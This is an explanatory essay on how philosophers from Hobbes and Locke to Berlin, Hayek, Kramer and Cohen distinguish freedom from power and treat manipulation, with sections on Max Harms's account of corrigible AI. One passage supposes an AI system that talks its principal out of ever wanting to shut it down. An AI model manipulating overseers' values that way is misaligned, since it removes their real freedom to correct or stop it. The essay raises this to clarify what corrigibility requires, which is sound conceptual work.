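# How freedom differs from power, and how manipulation undermines freedom

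## What do freedom, power and manipulation mean?

In political philosophy, freedom usually means that nothing outside a person stops her from doing what she might do. Power means that she can bring about what she wants through her own actions. The two tend to rise and fall together, and people swap the words in ordinary speech without much harm. But in some hard cases the two differ, and philosophers have argued about those cases since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. Some of the hardest involve manipulation, because someone can steer a person by changing what she believes or wants, without putting any obstacle in her way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, now need the same distinctions to say what an AI system must leave to the people it serves.

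Suppose a woman is in a building with four exits, one in each wall. All four doors open, she can walk, and she knows the building. She wants to go home by the north exit because it is nearest her bus stop. The examples that follow change one thing at a time.

Suppose a woman can leave by any of four exits, and someone locks the north one. She can still leave by the other three, but hardly anyone would deny that she has lost a freedom, and with it the power to leave by the north exit.

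If all four doors are open but she has broken her leg in an accidental fall, she can do less than if one door were locked, because she can't reach any of the four. She has lost the power to leave. Yet many people find it odd to say that she isn't free to leave, since the doors are open and nobody is keeping her in.

Or she is healthy again, and a guard falsely tells her that the north door is locked. She believes him and leaves by the east door. She could have left by the north door in the sense that it would have opened if she had pushed it, but in another sense she couldn't, because the guard had made sure she would never push it.

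In the last variation, the guard manipulates her for weeks until she wants to stay. She knows the doors are open, and she does what she wants. If we measure freedom by the number of open doors, she has lost none. Many people would still say that he has taken her freedom. Others would say that he has wronged her by taking her autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own values and reasoning, but has not reduced her freedom.

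An option is something a person could do or bring about if they tried. The condition "if they tried" means that the north exit remains an option for the woman who has heard the guard's lie, and all four exits remain options for the woman who has come to want to stay. A constraint is anything that stops a person from taking an option or makes it harder to take. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a false belief or an unwanted desire is a constraint in this sense.

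Power to act, as defined at the start, also differs from power over others, which is the ability to affect what another person does, believes or wants. The guard has power over the woman both when he locks the door and when he lies. When she has a broken leg, she loses power to act, but nobody gains power over her. Manipulation is one use of power over others. It influences a person's beliefs, desires or choices through something other than force or fair persuasion. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and the hard part is saying what makes persuasion fair.

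### Negative and positive freedom

Most discussions start from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which separates two things people mean when they ask how free someone is. Negative freedom concerns how much she can do without other people interfering. Positive freedom concerns who or what controls her, and whether she is her own master.

On this account, negative freedom is a relation between people. Berlin thought it would be eccentric to call a man coerced because he can't jump ten feet in the air, can't read because he is blind, or can't follow the darker pages of Hegel. He treats lameness that prevents running the same way. So the locked exit reduces the woman's political freedom, but the broken leg doesn't, at least if she fell by herself. Berlin is less consistent about whether the interference has to be deliberate. He writes that coercion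 implies deliberate interference, but then judges oppression by the part that others play in frustrating someone's wishes "with or without the intention of doing so".

Berlin, the best-known defender of negative freedom, explains in a long note why we shouldn't say that locking one of her four doors removes a quarter of her negative freedom. The extent of a person's freedom seems to him to depend on how many possibilities are open to her, how easy each one is, how much each matters in her plan of life, how far other people deliberately opened or closed them, and what value her society puts on them. Possibilities can't be counted exactly, as apples can, so any count is impressionistic. If she uses a wheelchair and only the north door has a ramp, locking that door removes nearly all of her freedom. Berlin also denies that having an alternative is enough to make an act free. Someone who betrays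 a friend under threat of torture could in theory have chosen the torture, but can still reasonably say that she did not act freely.

Positive freedom begins instead from the wish to be moved by "conscious purposes which are my own". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who is not in control of her choices even though no one interferes with her. There are no roadblocks, and nobody forces her to turn left or right. But she is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to the tobacconist before it closes, knowing that she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about.

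The woman who has come to want to stay looks unfree by this standard, since the purpose she acts on is the guard's. This may be a reason to adopt positive freedom, but Berlin worried about how people use the idea. Once a person is divided into a higher self and a lower one, someone else can claim to know what the higher self wants. Suppose the guard locks all four doors and explains that he is setting the woman free, because her real, rational self wishes to remain indoors. Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim also that they have chosen the coercion, and so are free while they struggle against it.

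Yet Berlin thought conditioning could harm freedom. Later in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he rejects the definition of negative freedom as the ability to do what one wishes, because it implies that a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditions people out of their original wishes has liberated them. Berlin thinks such a person has created the very antithesis of political freedom. But it isn't obvious that the negative concept supports this conclusion. If the woman's freedom depends on which doors are open and not on what she wants, then the guard who changes her wants has not made her freer, but nothing in this account implies that she is less free either.

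### One formula for both

The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum thought that the division of freedom into two concepts rested on a confusion. In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), he argued that any intelligible claim about a person's freedom has the form "x is free from y to do or become z", where x is an agent, y is a constraint or barrier, and z is an action or a condition of character or circumstance. People often leave out one of these parts and let the context supply it. "Free beer", for example, means that people are free from the usual need to pay in order to drink it. Every case of freedom therefore involves both "freedom from" and "freedom to", so nobody can sensibly prefer one to the other.

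MacCallum disputes a familiar way of distinguishing negative from positive theorists of freedom, which is that negative theorists think only the presence of something can make a person unfree, while positive theorists think an absence can too. He gives the example of a man locked in chains. A negative theorist could say that the man is unfree because the chains are there or because he lacks a key.

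The formula is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Few would dispute that, with the exit locked, the woman is not free from the lock to leave by the north door. With the broken leg, everyone agrees who the agent is and what she can't do, but people disagree about whether an injury can count as y. With the guard's lie, the possible y is a belief. The case of the woman who wants to stay is harder because it is also unclear who x is. If x is the woman with all her present desires, nothing stands in her way, but if x is the woman whose values the guard overrode, the new desire is itself the obstacle.

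MacCallum advised asking what people are free from and what they are free to do, rather than simply whether they are free. He imagines a man, Smith, who is legally allowed to leave his country but might lack the fare or have promised someone that he will stay. Until a speaker says which obstacles count, "Smith is free to leave" may mislead without being false. The formula also makes sense of claims that a restraint has freed someone, without assuming a hidden higher self. If a town requires pedestrians to use marked crossings and gives them right of way there, Smith can no longer cross where he likes, but he no longer has to yield to cars while he is on a crossing.

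Not everyone accepts that this formula covers every conception of freedom. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out using a distinction of Charles Taylor's, is that the formula describes possibilities, whereas self-mastery is something a person exercises. Someone can have every opportunity to direct her own life and never do it. Eric Nelson has answered that classic positive theorists such as T. H. Green did understand freedom as an absence of constraints, but counted far more things as constraints. In the London Review of Books essay *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner sides with Berlin and credits him with a successful case against the one-concept view. Whoever is right, the formula seems worth keeping because it requires each side to say what it counts as a constraint, though it doesn't settle what should count as one.

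Negative theorists tend to count only external obstacles to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "external" can refer to an obstacle's location or to its origin. A lock is external in both senses, and an inborn phobia of doorways is internal in both. The woman's desire to stay is internal in location but external in origin, because the guard put it in her head. So defining freedom as the absence of external constraint doesn't settle whether brainwashing makes a person unfree unless we specify which sense of "external" we mean.

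### What an AI system should leave to people

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had a practical reason to be precise about freedom. In 2024 he proposed building AI systems whose only goal is to be corrigible. A corrigible system helps its principal, the person or group whose instructions and corrections it should follow, to correct it, change it or shut it down. In Harms's fuller definition, the system empowers the principal to "freely fix flaws" in it. He included "freely" to rule out a system that secretly or openly controls the principal. The principal would not be in charge of such a system even if it shut down every time they used its off switch.

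Power, for Harms, runs along a causal chain. A person has power over some part of the world to the extent that her values shape it through her actions, in such a way that those values get satisfied. The woman wants to be outside, so she pushes the door, so she ends up outside. If firefighters carry her out while she is unconscious, she gets what she wanted but has exercised no power, because her own action played no part. Power comes in degrees, and a person can have plenty of it over one thing and none over another. She can also have it over things she doesn't care about. The test there is to imagine her with different values and ask whether she would then affect the thing in question. (Harms later tried to turn power into a number, with a formula that he has since discarded.)

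In his account, a person does something freely when the external world doesn't constrain her. Handcuffs make her less free because they disempower her. He also requires that nothing external manipulate her values, or control her information processing so as to screen off certain outcomes, which means keeping them out of her thinking. The guard's lie screens off the north exit. She doesn't consider leaving that way because, as far as she knows, it isn't an option.

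Harms writes that "power is a subset of freedom". This makes better sense as a claim that power is one condition of freedom than as a literal claim that anyone with the power to do something is free to do it, which his next sentence rules out. For the woman to leave freely, no outside constraint can have taken away her power to leave, and no outside influence can be manipulating what she values or hiding outcomes from her. She can therefore lose freedom by losing power to an external constraint, or through manipulation that leaves her power unchanged.

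The qualification "external" is needed here too. Harms treats an agent's body as part of the agent, so the woman's leg giving way is not clearly an external constraint. His definitions therefore do not settle whether the broken leg reduces her freedom or only her power.

He also uses "manipulation" more loosely than this reading requires. In the same text he applies it to handcuffing someone, blocking her path and shining a light in her eyes to spoil her night vision, and he even suggests that manipulation and disempowerment are synonyms. If they were synonyms, his extra requirement for freedom would add nothing to the condition about power. The guard's lie shows why the suggestion is tempting. The woman wants to leave by the north exit, but given what she now believes, acting on that wish won't get her through it, so the lie plausibly deprives her of power as well as freedom.

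The woman who wants to stay is different. Harms's own test is to imagine that she wanted to leave, and in that case she would walk out. She still has power over the exits, and every day that she stays, her own choices satisfy her values. An AI system that talked its principal out of ever wanting to shut it down would be in the guard's position. The shutdown button would still work if the principal pressed it. But Harms's definition of freedom requires more than the power to press it, so she would be less free than before, because the system has influenced the values that would have led her to press it.

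## Can a person be free to do something they have no power to do?

The woman with the broken leg can't reach any of the four exits, though every door is open and nobody wants to keep her in. The best-known argument that she has lost no freedom comes from Thomas Hobbes, in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, such as walls, chains and river banks. But when the impediment lies in "the constitution of the thing itself", he writes, people say that the thing lacks the power to move, not the liberty. His examples are a stone that lies still and a man "fastened to his bed by sickness".

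Berlin takes up a remark by the eighteenth-century French philosopher Helvétius that a man's inability to fly like an eagle or swim like a whale is not a lack of freedom.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), defines liberty as the absence of coercion by other people. He warns against the broader phrase "absence of external impediment", which he takes to mean effective power to do whatever we want. That can't be right about Hobbes, since the sick man meets no external impediment and still lacks the power to get up. But Hobbes and Hayek would disagree if snow piled up overnight against all four doors. Hobbes would have to say that the woman had lost her liberty to leave, because an external body was in her way, whatever put it there. On Hayek's definition, she would be as free as she was the day before.

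Hayek separates freedom from power mainly because a person can have a great deal of one and little of the other. A courtier who lives in luxury but must do whatever his prince orders may be less free than a poor peasant. A general in charge of an army may be less free than the poorest shepherd, because a superior can change all his plans with a word. A penniless vagabond is freer than a conscripted soldier who has security. Hayek doesn't claim that the vagabond is better off. He says that being free may mean being free to starve, and that liberty may not always seem preferable to other goods.

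These comparisons make it plausible that a person's power and her freedom are different quantities. They don't yet show that anyone can be free to do a particular thing she is unable to do. The general can march an army across a border and the shepherd can't, but the comparison doesn't show that the shepherd is free to do it.

### Freedom as effective power

John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, treats liberty as a kind of power. A man is free so far as he has the power both to do something and to refrain from it, according to which his own mind prefers. If a bridge breaks under a man and he falls into the water, he isn't free in falling, because he would rather not fall but has no power to stop.

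For Locke, then, the source of an inability doesn't matter. He mentions palsy, a form of paralysis, alongside the stocks, a wooden frame that held an offender's legs. Both prevent a man from moving his legs as he chooses, and in both cases, Locke says, "there is want of freedom". Hobbes would say that the stocks take away the man's liberty, while palsy takes away only his power. The two also disagree about whether objects can be free. Hobbes says that water has liberty when nothing dams it, but Locke says that a tennis ball is never free, whether moving or at rest, because it doesn't think or prefer anything.

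Locke sounds more like Hayek in his *Second Treatise*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as saying that to be at liberty is to be "free from restraint and violence from others". He may have been inconsistent, but he was also writing about two different subjects. In the *Essay* he asks which of a man's movements are up to him, and palsy matters to that as much as being locked in the stocks. The *Treatise* is about what people may do to one another, so palsy is irrelevant there because no one inflicts it.

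The American philosopher John Dewey used the idea of liberty as power for political ends. Hayek quotes him and the economist J. R. Commons as spreading the doctrine that liberty is "effective power to do specific things" and that the demand for liberty is the demand for power. In *Liberty and Social Control* (1935), Dewey argues that such power is always relative to how power is distributed. He thinks one group has effective power only in relation to what other groups can and can't do, just as water runs downhill only because of a difference in levels. Liberty in one place therefore always comes with restraint in another, and a group that demands to keep its powers is also demanding that everyone else make do with theirs. For this reason, Dewey calls liberty a social question and not an individual one. In *The Future of Liberalism*, an address published the same year, he faults earlier liberals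 for treating liberty as a "ready-made possession" of the individual.

Dewey's argument is convincing about some powers. If the guard holds the only key to the north door, the woman can gain the ability to use it only if he loses some control over it. The argument is much less convincing about her broken leg, because when the bone heals, she regains the power to walk out without anyone else losing a power. So it works best for powers that other people can block, which defenders of negative freedom also care about.

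One can equate freedom with ability without accepting Dewey's claim about distribution. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs writes of "real freedom", which requires that a person have both the means and the permission to do what she might want to do. The economist Amartya Sen writes of capability, meaning what a person is actually able to do and to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts both among the writers who count obstacles of every origin as limits on freedom, so that being unfree is the same as being unable. By that standard, the lock, the snow and the broken leg all reduce the woman's freedom, and giving her crutches makes her freer.

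Thinking of power as ability doesn't commit anyone to this view. Peter Morriss thinks of power that way, but in *What Is Freedom if It Is Not Power?* (2012) he asks what the concept of freedom does that the concept of power doesn't. The encyclopedia lists him with those who see unfreedom as a relation between people. It lists Andreas Schmidt there too, although Schmidt has since grouped his own view with those of Sen, Van Parijs and the philosopher Matthew Kramer. These classifications conflict only if "free" and "unfree" are exact opposites, which Kramer denies. He thinks a person is free to do something only if they are able to do it, and unfree to do it only if other people prevent them, so there are things a person is neither free nor unfree to do.

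### Four combinations

If freedom and power are different, it should be possible to have either without the other. The table uses only the north door example, and each cell gives the case that someone who separates freedom from power would most naturally put there.

| | Able to leave by the north door | Unable to leave by the north door |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave by it | The door is open, she can walk, and nobody minds which exit she uses. | The door is open and nobody minds, but her leg is broken. |
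| Unfree to leave by it | The door is open and she can walk, but the guard will beat her if she uses it. | She can walk, but the guard has locked the door. |

Nobody disputes that someone who can walk unhindered through an open door is both free and able to leave. It is almost as clear that someone behind a locked door is neither. In Locke's version of the locked door, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see and locks him in. The man wakes up, is glad of the company, and stays willingly. Locke says that he stays voluntarily but isn't free to go. He might well stay if the door were open, but with it locked, he couldn't leave.

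The same thing could happen to the woman without her ever finding out. The guard could lock all four doors while she is absorbed in a book and unlock them an hour later, before she looks up. She wasn't free to leave during that hour, even though she had no wish to.

A definition that ties freedom to what a person actually wants gets Locke's case wrong. Hobbes says in one place that a man's liberty consists in finding "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. Read literally, this makes Locke's contented man free, since he wills to stay and nothing stops him from staying. Hobbes also says that a creature shut in by walls isn't at liberty to go further, which gives the better answer. As the encyclopedia explains, negative theorists now tend to avoid this problem by asking whether anything prevents a person from doing whatever she *might* want to do. The contented slave raises a further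 problem if his master has produced the contentment, but nobody has manipulated the man in Locke's room.

The guard's threat to beat her is meant to show that someone can be able to do something and yet unfree to do it. Hobbes would deny this, because he holds that fear and liberty are consistent. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does it "very willingly", and a man who pays a debt only because he fears prison was at liberty not to pay. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Thomas Hobbes on the Proper Signification of Liberty* (1990), points out that Hobbes distinguishes forcing people from compelling them. Forcing someone makes it physically impossible for him to refrain, while compelling him coerces his will. For Hobbes, only force takes away liberty. The pure negative view of freedom also holds that only what makes an action impossible takes away the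 freedom to do it. On both views, the woman is free to walk through the north door, because she can do so and take the beating.

Hayek can't agree, since coercion as he defines it works this way. The coerced person still chooses, but he chooses the lesser evil in a situation that someone else has arranged for their own ends. Hobbes also has a second sense of liberty, in which the woman under threat may be unfree. He calls civil laws "artificial chains", which hold people because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. A subject is at liberty to do whatever the sovereign has left unregulated. If the law forbids anyone to use the north door, she is still at liberty to use it as a body that can move, but not as a subject.

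If she is unfree in this case, having the power to do something isn't enough for being free to do it. Someone who equates the two can reply by describing the action more finely. She has the power to leave by the north door, but not to leave by it and get home unhurt. According to the encyclopedia, negative theorists such as Ian Carter and Kramer make a similar move when they count the combinations of acts that others prevent as well as the single acts. Described this way, the threat is like the locked door, because she is unable to do the very thing she is unfree to do. The reply works, but it preserves the equation of freedom with power only by changing which action is under discussion.

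People who separate freedom from power disagree about cases like the broken leg. Hobbes never quite says that the sick man is free to get up. He defines a "freeman" as someone whom nothing hinders from doing what he wills "in those things, which by his strength and wit he is able to do", and the sick man isn't able to get out of bed. M. M. Goldsmith took Hobbes to mean that a person is unfree only when something restrains him from acting as he wishes, which would leave us free to do anything that nobody stops us from doing. Skinner objects that for Hobbes, if an action is beyond our powers, the question of freedom doesn't arise. Skinner's reading fits the wording better. If he is right, Hobbes doesn't believe that anyone is ever "free but unable", though he is the usual authority for that idea. On this reading, the sick man is neither free nor unfree to get up, which is also what Kramer would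 say about him.

By Hayek's definition, we can call the injured woman free because nobody is coercing her. But he prefers to speak of liberty as a single condition and is suspicious of separate liberties to do particular things, which he thinks appear only where liberty is lacking.

### Is it idle to call her free?

If a friend told the injured woman that she was free to leave whenever she liked, she could fairly take it as a joke. She can't use that freedom, and the friend seems to be presenting a fact about the doors as a fact about her.

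But she does learn something from being told that she is free to leave. Suppose her leg is broken on two evenings, and on one of them the guard has also locked all four doors. She can't leave on either evening, so if we describe only what she is able to do, we describe both evenings the same way. That leaves out what the guard has done to her, which will matter as soon as her leg heals. With the doors open, a doctor can solve her whole problem, but with the doors locked, she also needs the guard to change his mind, or somebody to change it for him. The encyclopedia reports a similar view among those who see unfreedom as a social relation, that mere inability is more a matter for engineers and medics than for political philosophers.

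Someone who equates freedom with ability can rightly answer that two obstacles are worse than one, and that the locks matter because she would need both removed. But to say which obstacle she should take up with the guard and which with the doctor, he has to distinguish them by where they came from, which is what he was trying to avoid.

The locks also raise a problem for the view that she is neither free nor unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Kramer's position as saying that other people make someone unfree when they prevent what she would otherwise be able to bring about. With a broken leg, she wouldn't otherwise be able to walk out. Taken literally, then, the summary implies that the guard who locks her in doesn't make her unfree to walk out until her leg heals, which is odd. Hobbes's definition of a freeman has the same problem. It seems simpler to say that she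 was free to leave while the doors were open and lost that freedom when the guard locked them, whatever the state of her leg.

Calling a person "free but unable" to do something means that nothing outside her stands in her way. The phrase is easy to misuse, though, because anyone who offers it as a consolation, or as proof that she has nothing to complain of, is claiming much more than that.

### When help is close at hand

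Freedom is easiest to separate from power when nobody can remedy the inability. No one could give a man the power to jump ten feet in the air, for example. The distinction is harder to draw when someone could easily help. Suppose a wheelchair stands in the corridor next to the guard, who could fetch it in a minute. He watches the woman try to crawl to the door but keeps reading his newspaper instead of helping her.

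For Hobbes this changes nothing, because her leg still stops her. For Sen and Van Parijs she was already unfree, and the wheelchair only shows how cheaply she could be made free. The case is most awkward for those who think that unfreedom is a relation between people. Many of them hold that an obstacle can make a person unfree even if nobody intended it, so long as somebody is responsible for it. According to the encyclopedia, David Miller, Kristján Kristjánsson and Ronen Shnayderman mean moral responsibility, while Felix Oppenheim and Kramer mean causal responsibility.

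If the guard owes the woman his help, someone who accepts the moral version can hold him responsible for her still being stuck. On that view she becomes unfree, though nothing about her leg or the doors has changed. On the causal version, whether she is unfree depends largely on whether leaving a wheelchair where it stands counts as causing her to stay.

On the moral version, a person can lose a freedom because surgery got cheaper. Suppose the only cure for her leg is an operation so expensive that nobody could be expected to pay for it. She is then merely unable to leave. If the price falls far enough that somebody owes her the operation, and he refuses to pay, she is unfree. This seems wrong, but it is less surprising if unfreedom is a relation, since a relation can begin without any change in her, just as an only child becomes an older sister when a sibling is born.

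Another response to the wheelchair case is that the guard wronged the woman without making her unfree. He refused her an easy kindness, and as a result she lacks the power to leave. This need not make light of what he did, since leaving an injured person on the floor may be worse than locking a door. The response preserves the distinction between freedom and power, but defenders of that distinction must give up the assumption that we wrong people only when we take away their freedom, because together the two would excuse the guard.

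### The worry about redistribution

Hayek also had a political reason for resisting Dewey's use of the word. He thought that treating liberty as power inevitably leads people to identify liberty with wealth, which lets them exploit the appeal of the word "liberty" to support a demand for redistributing wealth. He didn't claim that the definition would justify any redistribution whatever. Dewey was open about his political aims. He wrote that more power at one point means less power somewhere else, and he regarded the movement for social control of industry, money and credit as part of the endless human struggle for liberation.

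The complaint is a weak reason for defining a word one way. Hayek himself says the definition of liberty must not depend on whether everybody regards this kind of liberty as a good thing. If we shouldn't adjust a definition to make liberty attractive, it is hard to see why we should do so to weaken our opponents' appeal. Besides, both sides can use the word's appeal. On a narrow definition, someone who opposes a tax can say he is defending liberty, and that those who would have received the money lose no liberty by going without it.

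Neither definition settles the policy anyway. A person who follows Dewey still has to weigh what the taxpayers lose, since on his account every gain in liberty comes with a restraint on somebody. A person who follows Hayek can favour redistribution because wealth is good for people, and Hayek agrees that wealth and freedom are both good things which most of us desire. The philosopher Hillel Steiner has even tried to ground a form of egalitarianism in negative liberty, as the encyclopedia notes. (Whether poverty is itself a constraint that other people impose is a separate dispute.)

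Hayek has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's politics. If we use one word for both the absence of coercion and the power to get things done, we will start to think that a person can trade a little of one for more of the other and end up with more freedom overall. Hayek denies that the two share any common element that could be added up this way, and says we should instead ask which we value more. This is a good reason to use two terms, but it doesn't settle which of the two things should be called "liberty". Dewey could accept the argument and keep using his phrase "effective liberties".

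### Hobbes's order and Harms's

Max Harms, in his account of corrigible AI, treats handcuffs as a loss of freedom because they are a loss of power. Hobbes distinguishes liberty from power, but for him too, handcuffs take away both. He says in an earlier chapter of *Leviathan* that external impediments may take away part of a man's power to do what he would. For Hobbes, a loss of power leaves liberty intact only when it comes from the man's own constitution, and Harms's word "external" leaves room for the same exception.

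Hobbes and Harms disagree about what freedom requires besides ability. Given that a person has the ability to do something, Hobbes asks only whether anything external hinders them from using it. His account has no room for Harms's further conditions about manipulated values and hidden outcomes. He says that every desire has a cause, in a chain that goes back to God, and that a man who acts on his desire is still at liberty. On this view, the woman whom the guard has manipulated into wanting to stay would be as free as anyone else, since everyone's desires have causes.

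A person who oversees an AI system can be in a similar position to the sick man. Suppose a principal can't correct a system because she doesn't understand how it works. Nothing external stops her. The obstacle is her own lack of knowledge, just as the man's is his own sickness. By Hobbes's division she lacks power but not liberty, so a system required only to leave her free could meet that requirement even though she remained unable to correct it. Harms avoids this problem because his definition also requires the system to empower her, which here would mean helping her to understand it.

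## Which losses of power are also losses of freedom?

Suppose the woman in the building with four exits is equally unable to leave on four different evenings. On the first, the guard handcuffs her to a radiator. On the second, a landslide buries all four doors. On the third, the guard locks up and goes home without realising she is still inside. On the fourth, she is too ill to stand, though a doctor could cure her within an hour if anyone sent for one. She loses the same amount of power each time, so we can't tell from that amount when she has also lost a freedom.

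Philosophers who distinguish losses of freedom from other losses of power usually look at where the constraint came from. They have proposed four alternative tests: a constraint takes away freedom only if it is outside the person's body, only if somebody put it there on purpose, only if somebody is morally responsible for it, or only if somebody caused it.

### Where the constraint came from

Hobbes's test is whether the constraint is outside the body. This gives a sensible result for the handcuffs, and it explains why he thinks a sick man lacks power rather than liberty. But suppose the guard instead injects the woman with a drug that paralyses her legs. The obstacle is now inside her body, so by Hobbes's test she is at liberty to leave, although the guard has only changed how he stops her. The test also implies that the landslide takes away her freedom, which anyone who thinks only people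 can make each other unfree will reject.

Berlin and Hayek ask instead whether somebody put the obstacle there on purpose. Berlin cites Rousseau's remark that ill will maddens us but the nature of things doesn't. An example from the philosopher Patrick Day makes this persuasive. A boss locks up and goes home, forgetting that his secretary is working late. In the morning he offers to make it up to her, and she forgives him. In Day's other version, the boss locks her in deliberately because he thinks she has been slacking, and she is furious. Day takes her different reactions to show that the boss violated her liberty only when he locked her in deliberately, and that otherwise he merely prevented her from leaving.

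Yet the secretary spends the same night in the same office. *On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes, 2025), a law thesis that collects many of these examples, points out that a boss who locked her in deliberately might also repent overnight and apologise. If she forgave him too, Day would have to say that this boss hadn't restricted her liberty either, which can't be right.

Matthew Kramer gives a better counterexample to the view that only deliberate obstacles make people unfree. Someone locks a room to confine one person, not knowing that a second person is also inside. On that view, the first person is unfree to leave and the second is merely unable to, though both are behind the same locked door. It is hard to believe that their freedom differs because of what the person who locked it knew.

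Anger is a poor guide to whether a restriction was intended. David Miller compares a law designed to stop him leaving the country with a law that makes him repay the cost of his training, which he can do only by staying. He might be angrier with the legislators who failed to see what their law would do than with the ones who sincerely meant to keep him in. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, agrees with Berlin that deliberate restrictions are disrespectful because they show ill will, but argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. If a dictator closes a road for his own convenience, without caring who gets stranded, the people he strands have good reason to resent it even though he wasn't targeting them.

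On Hayek's account, the intention test implies that a person whom the market leaves poor has not lost any freedom, because nobody intends the overall result of millions of people buying and selling. Brookes replies that people can often foresee results they don't intend. That seems right, but it changes the question from what people intended to what they should answer for, and Miller builds his own test on this second question.

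Miller thinks that when we call a person unfree, we are saying that an obstacle needs justifying and calling on other people to justify it. This makes sense only if some person or group is morally responsible for the obstacle. Someone can be responsible without being to blame, because they may have an excellent justification. The person they obstruct is then still unfree, but justifiably so.

Miller holds that an obstacle makes someone unfree only if another person is morally responsible for it, and he tests this on six cases about a man shut in a room. If somebody shuts the door to confine him, he is unfree. If the wind blows it shut when nobody is nearby and nobody has the job of checking, he is only unable to leave. He is unfree if somebody negligently shuts the door without looking inside, or if the wind shuts it and the person who should check the rooms at seven o'clock is off on a private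 errand. But suppose that at half past six he calls to a passer-by, who knows about the seven o'clock check and is too busy to stop. Miller says the passer-by isn't morally responsible for the man's confinement. So it seems the man becomes unfree only at seven, when the check is missed, though nothing in the room has changed.

In the last case, the man hides in a cupboard. The person checking the rooms looks round, sees nobody and closes the door. Miller says that the man isn't unfree, because the checker did everything anyone could reasonably expect. Felix Oppenheim disagrees, because the checker shut him in. Oppenheim's answer seems better. On finding out, the checker would probably say "I'm so sorry, I had no idea you were in there", and he would be apologising for having shut somebody in.

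Miller's test works best when somebody neglects a duty, as with the private errand. It can also count the untreated illness as a loss of freedom, but only if someone owed the woman a doctor, and that is what people dispute about health care. Kristján Kristjánsson has tried to make the test more precise by asking whether there is an objective reason, however easily outweighed, to expect someone to remove the obstacle. Ronen Shnayderman asks whether someone can be praised or blamed for creating it. He counts only actions, so a person who merely fails to remove an obstacle makes nobody unfree. Kramer's objection applies to all of these versions. He wants to establish whether somebody has made a person unfree before arguing about whether they were right to, but Miller's test makes us settle some of the moral argument first.

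Kramer and Hillel Steiner therefore ask only whether a person caused the obstacle. By this test, anyone locked in a room by someone else is unfree to leave, whether the person who locked the door was malicious, careless or blameless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steiner thinks that counting only some human-caused obstacles is arbitrary and usually comes from ideological bias. Kramer also counts what other people are disposed to do, so a guard who would tackle the woman at the door makes her unfree to leave even if she never goes near it.

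Miller has a counterexample to this too. Someone throws away an apple seed, which grows into a tree, and many years later the tree causes a rockfall that traps a person in a cave. Miller thinks it ludicrous to say that whoever threw the seed made that person unfree. Oppenheim can mostly avoid saying so, because he gives less weight to a cause the further it is from its effect. Kramer accepts that the person was made unfree. This is less absurd than it sounds, since he isn't blaming anyone, but it raises the question of why it should matter whether a person is unfree or just unable. Peter Morriss imagines a farmer who has read Kramer and wants to prevent unfreedom but doesn't mind mere inability. When the farmer finds someone trapped behind a boulder, he asks how it got there. On Kramer's view, he would also need to ask whether the boulder fell because of a tree that grew from a seed someone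 threw away.

(Kramer gives no such advice, and nothing stops him from thinking that inability can be as urgent as unfreedom.)

Kramer doesn't count failures to act as sources of unfreedom. If he did, he says, we would all be unfree to visit Mars, provided that humanity could get us there by spending its resources differently. Brookes thinks this is inconsistent, because Kramer counts very remote causes on the grounds that we can decide later which of them call for a response. Brookes would count failures to act on the same grounds. Almost everything a person was unable to do would then also be something they were unfree to do, a result that Brookes accepts and Kramer doesn't.

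The table applies the tests to the woman's four evenings. "Yes" means that the constraint takes away her freedom to leave.

| | Is it outside her body? | Did someone do it on purpose? | Is someone morally responsible? | Did someone cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcuffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landslide | Yes | No | No, unless someone should have prevented or cleared it | No, unless human action set it off |
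| Door locked by accident | Yes | No | Yes, if the guard should have checked | Yes |
| Curable illness left untreated | No | No | Yes, if someone owed her treatment | No, if failures to act don't count |

The handcuffs are the only case on which all four tests agree. Kramer's test seems the best for determining what a person is free to do, because it doesn't make her freedom depend on what somebody else knew, wanted or owed her. It is much worse at explaining why she should care whether a person or a rockfall is trapping her.

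### Is lack of money lack of freedom?

Berlin lists poverty with ignorance and feebleness as things that can keep a man from using his liberty without taking it away. In *The First and the Last*, he says that a poor man is at liberty to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use that liberty. He allows that a man-made economic system may have prevented the man from earning more, but he calls that a loss of the freedom to earn money, not of the freedom to rent the room.

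Berlin didn't think this made poverty unimportant. He admired Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which he described as a compromise between individual liberty and economic security. In *Freedom and Money* (2001), his friend and former student G. A. Cohen agreed with him about the New Deal but thought he had described it wrongly.

Cohen sets out an argument that he attributes to the political right. According to this argument, interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means doesn't. Someone without money lacks means but isn't being interfered with, so poverty doesn't reduce her freedom. If the primary task of government is to protect freedom, then relieving poverty is no part of that task. Berlin and the American philosopher John Rawls both accepted that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, though Rawls added that it affects the worth of liberty. They avoided the conclusion about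 government by denying that protecting freedom comes before everything else.

People on the left often attack the first premise by asking how anyone can be free to do what she is unable to do. Cohen instead attacks the claim that someone without money merely lacks means. In his example, a woman can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is physically able to walk to the train and board it, but if she tries, someone will stop her or throw her off. Likewise, if she takes a sweater from Selfridge's, the London department store, without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. So other people's interference prevents her from having the sweater, and the function of money is to remove that interference.

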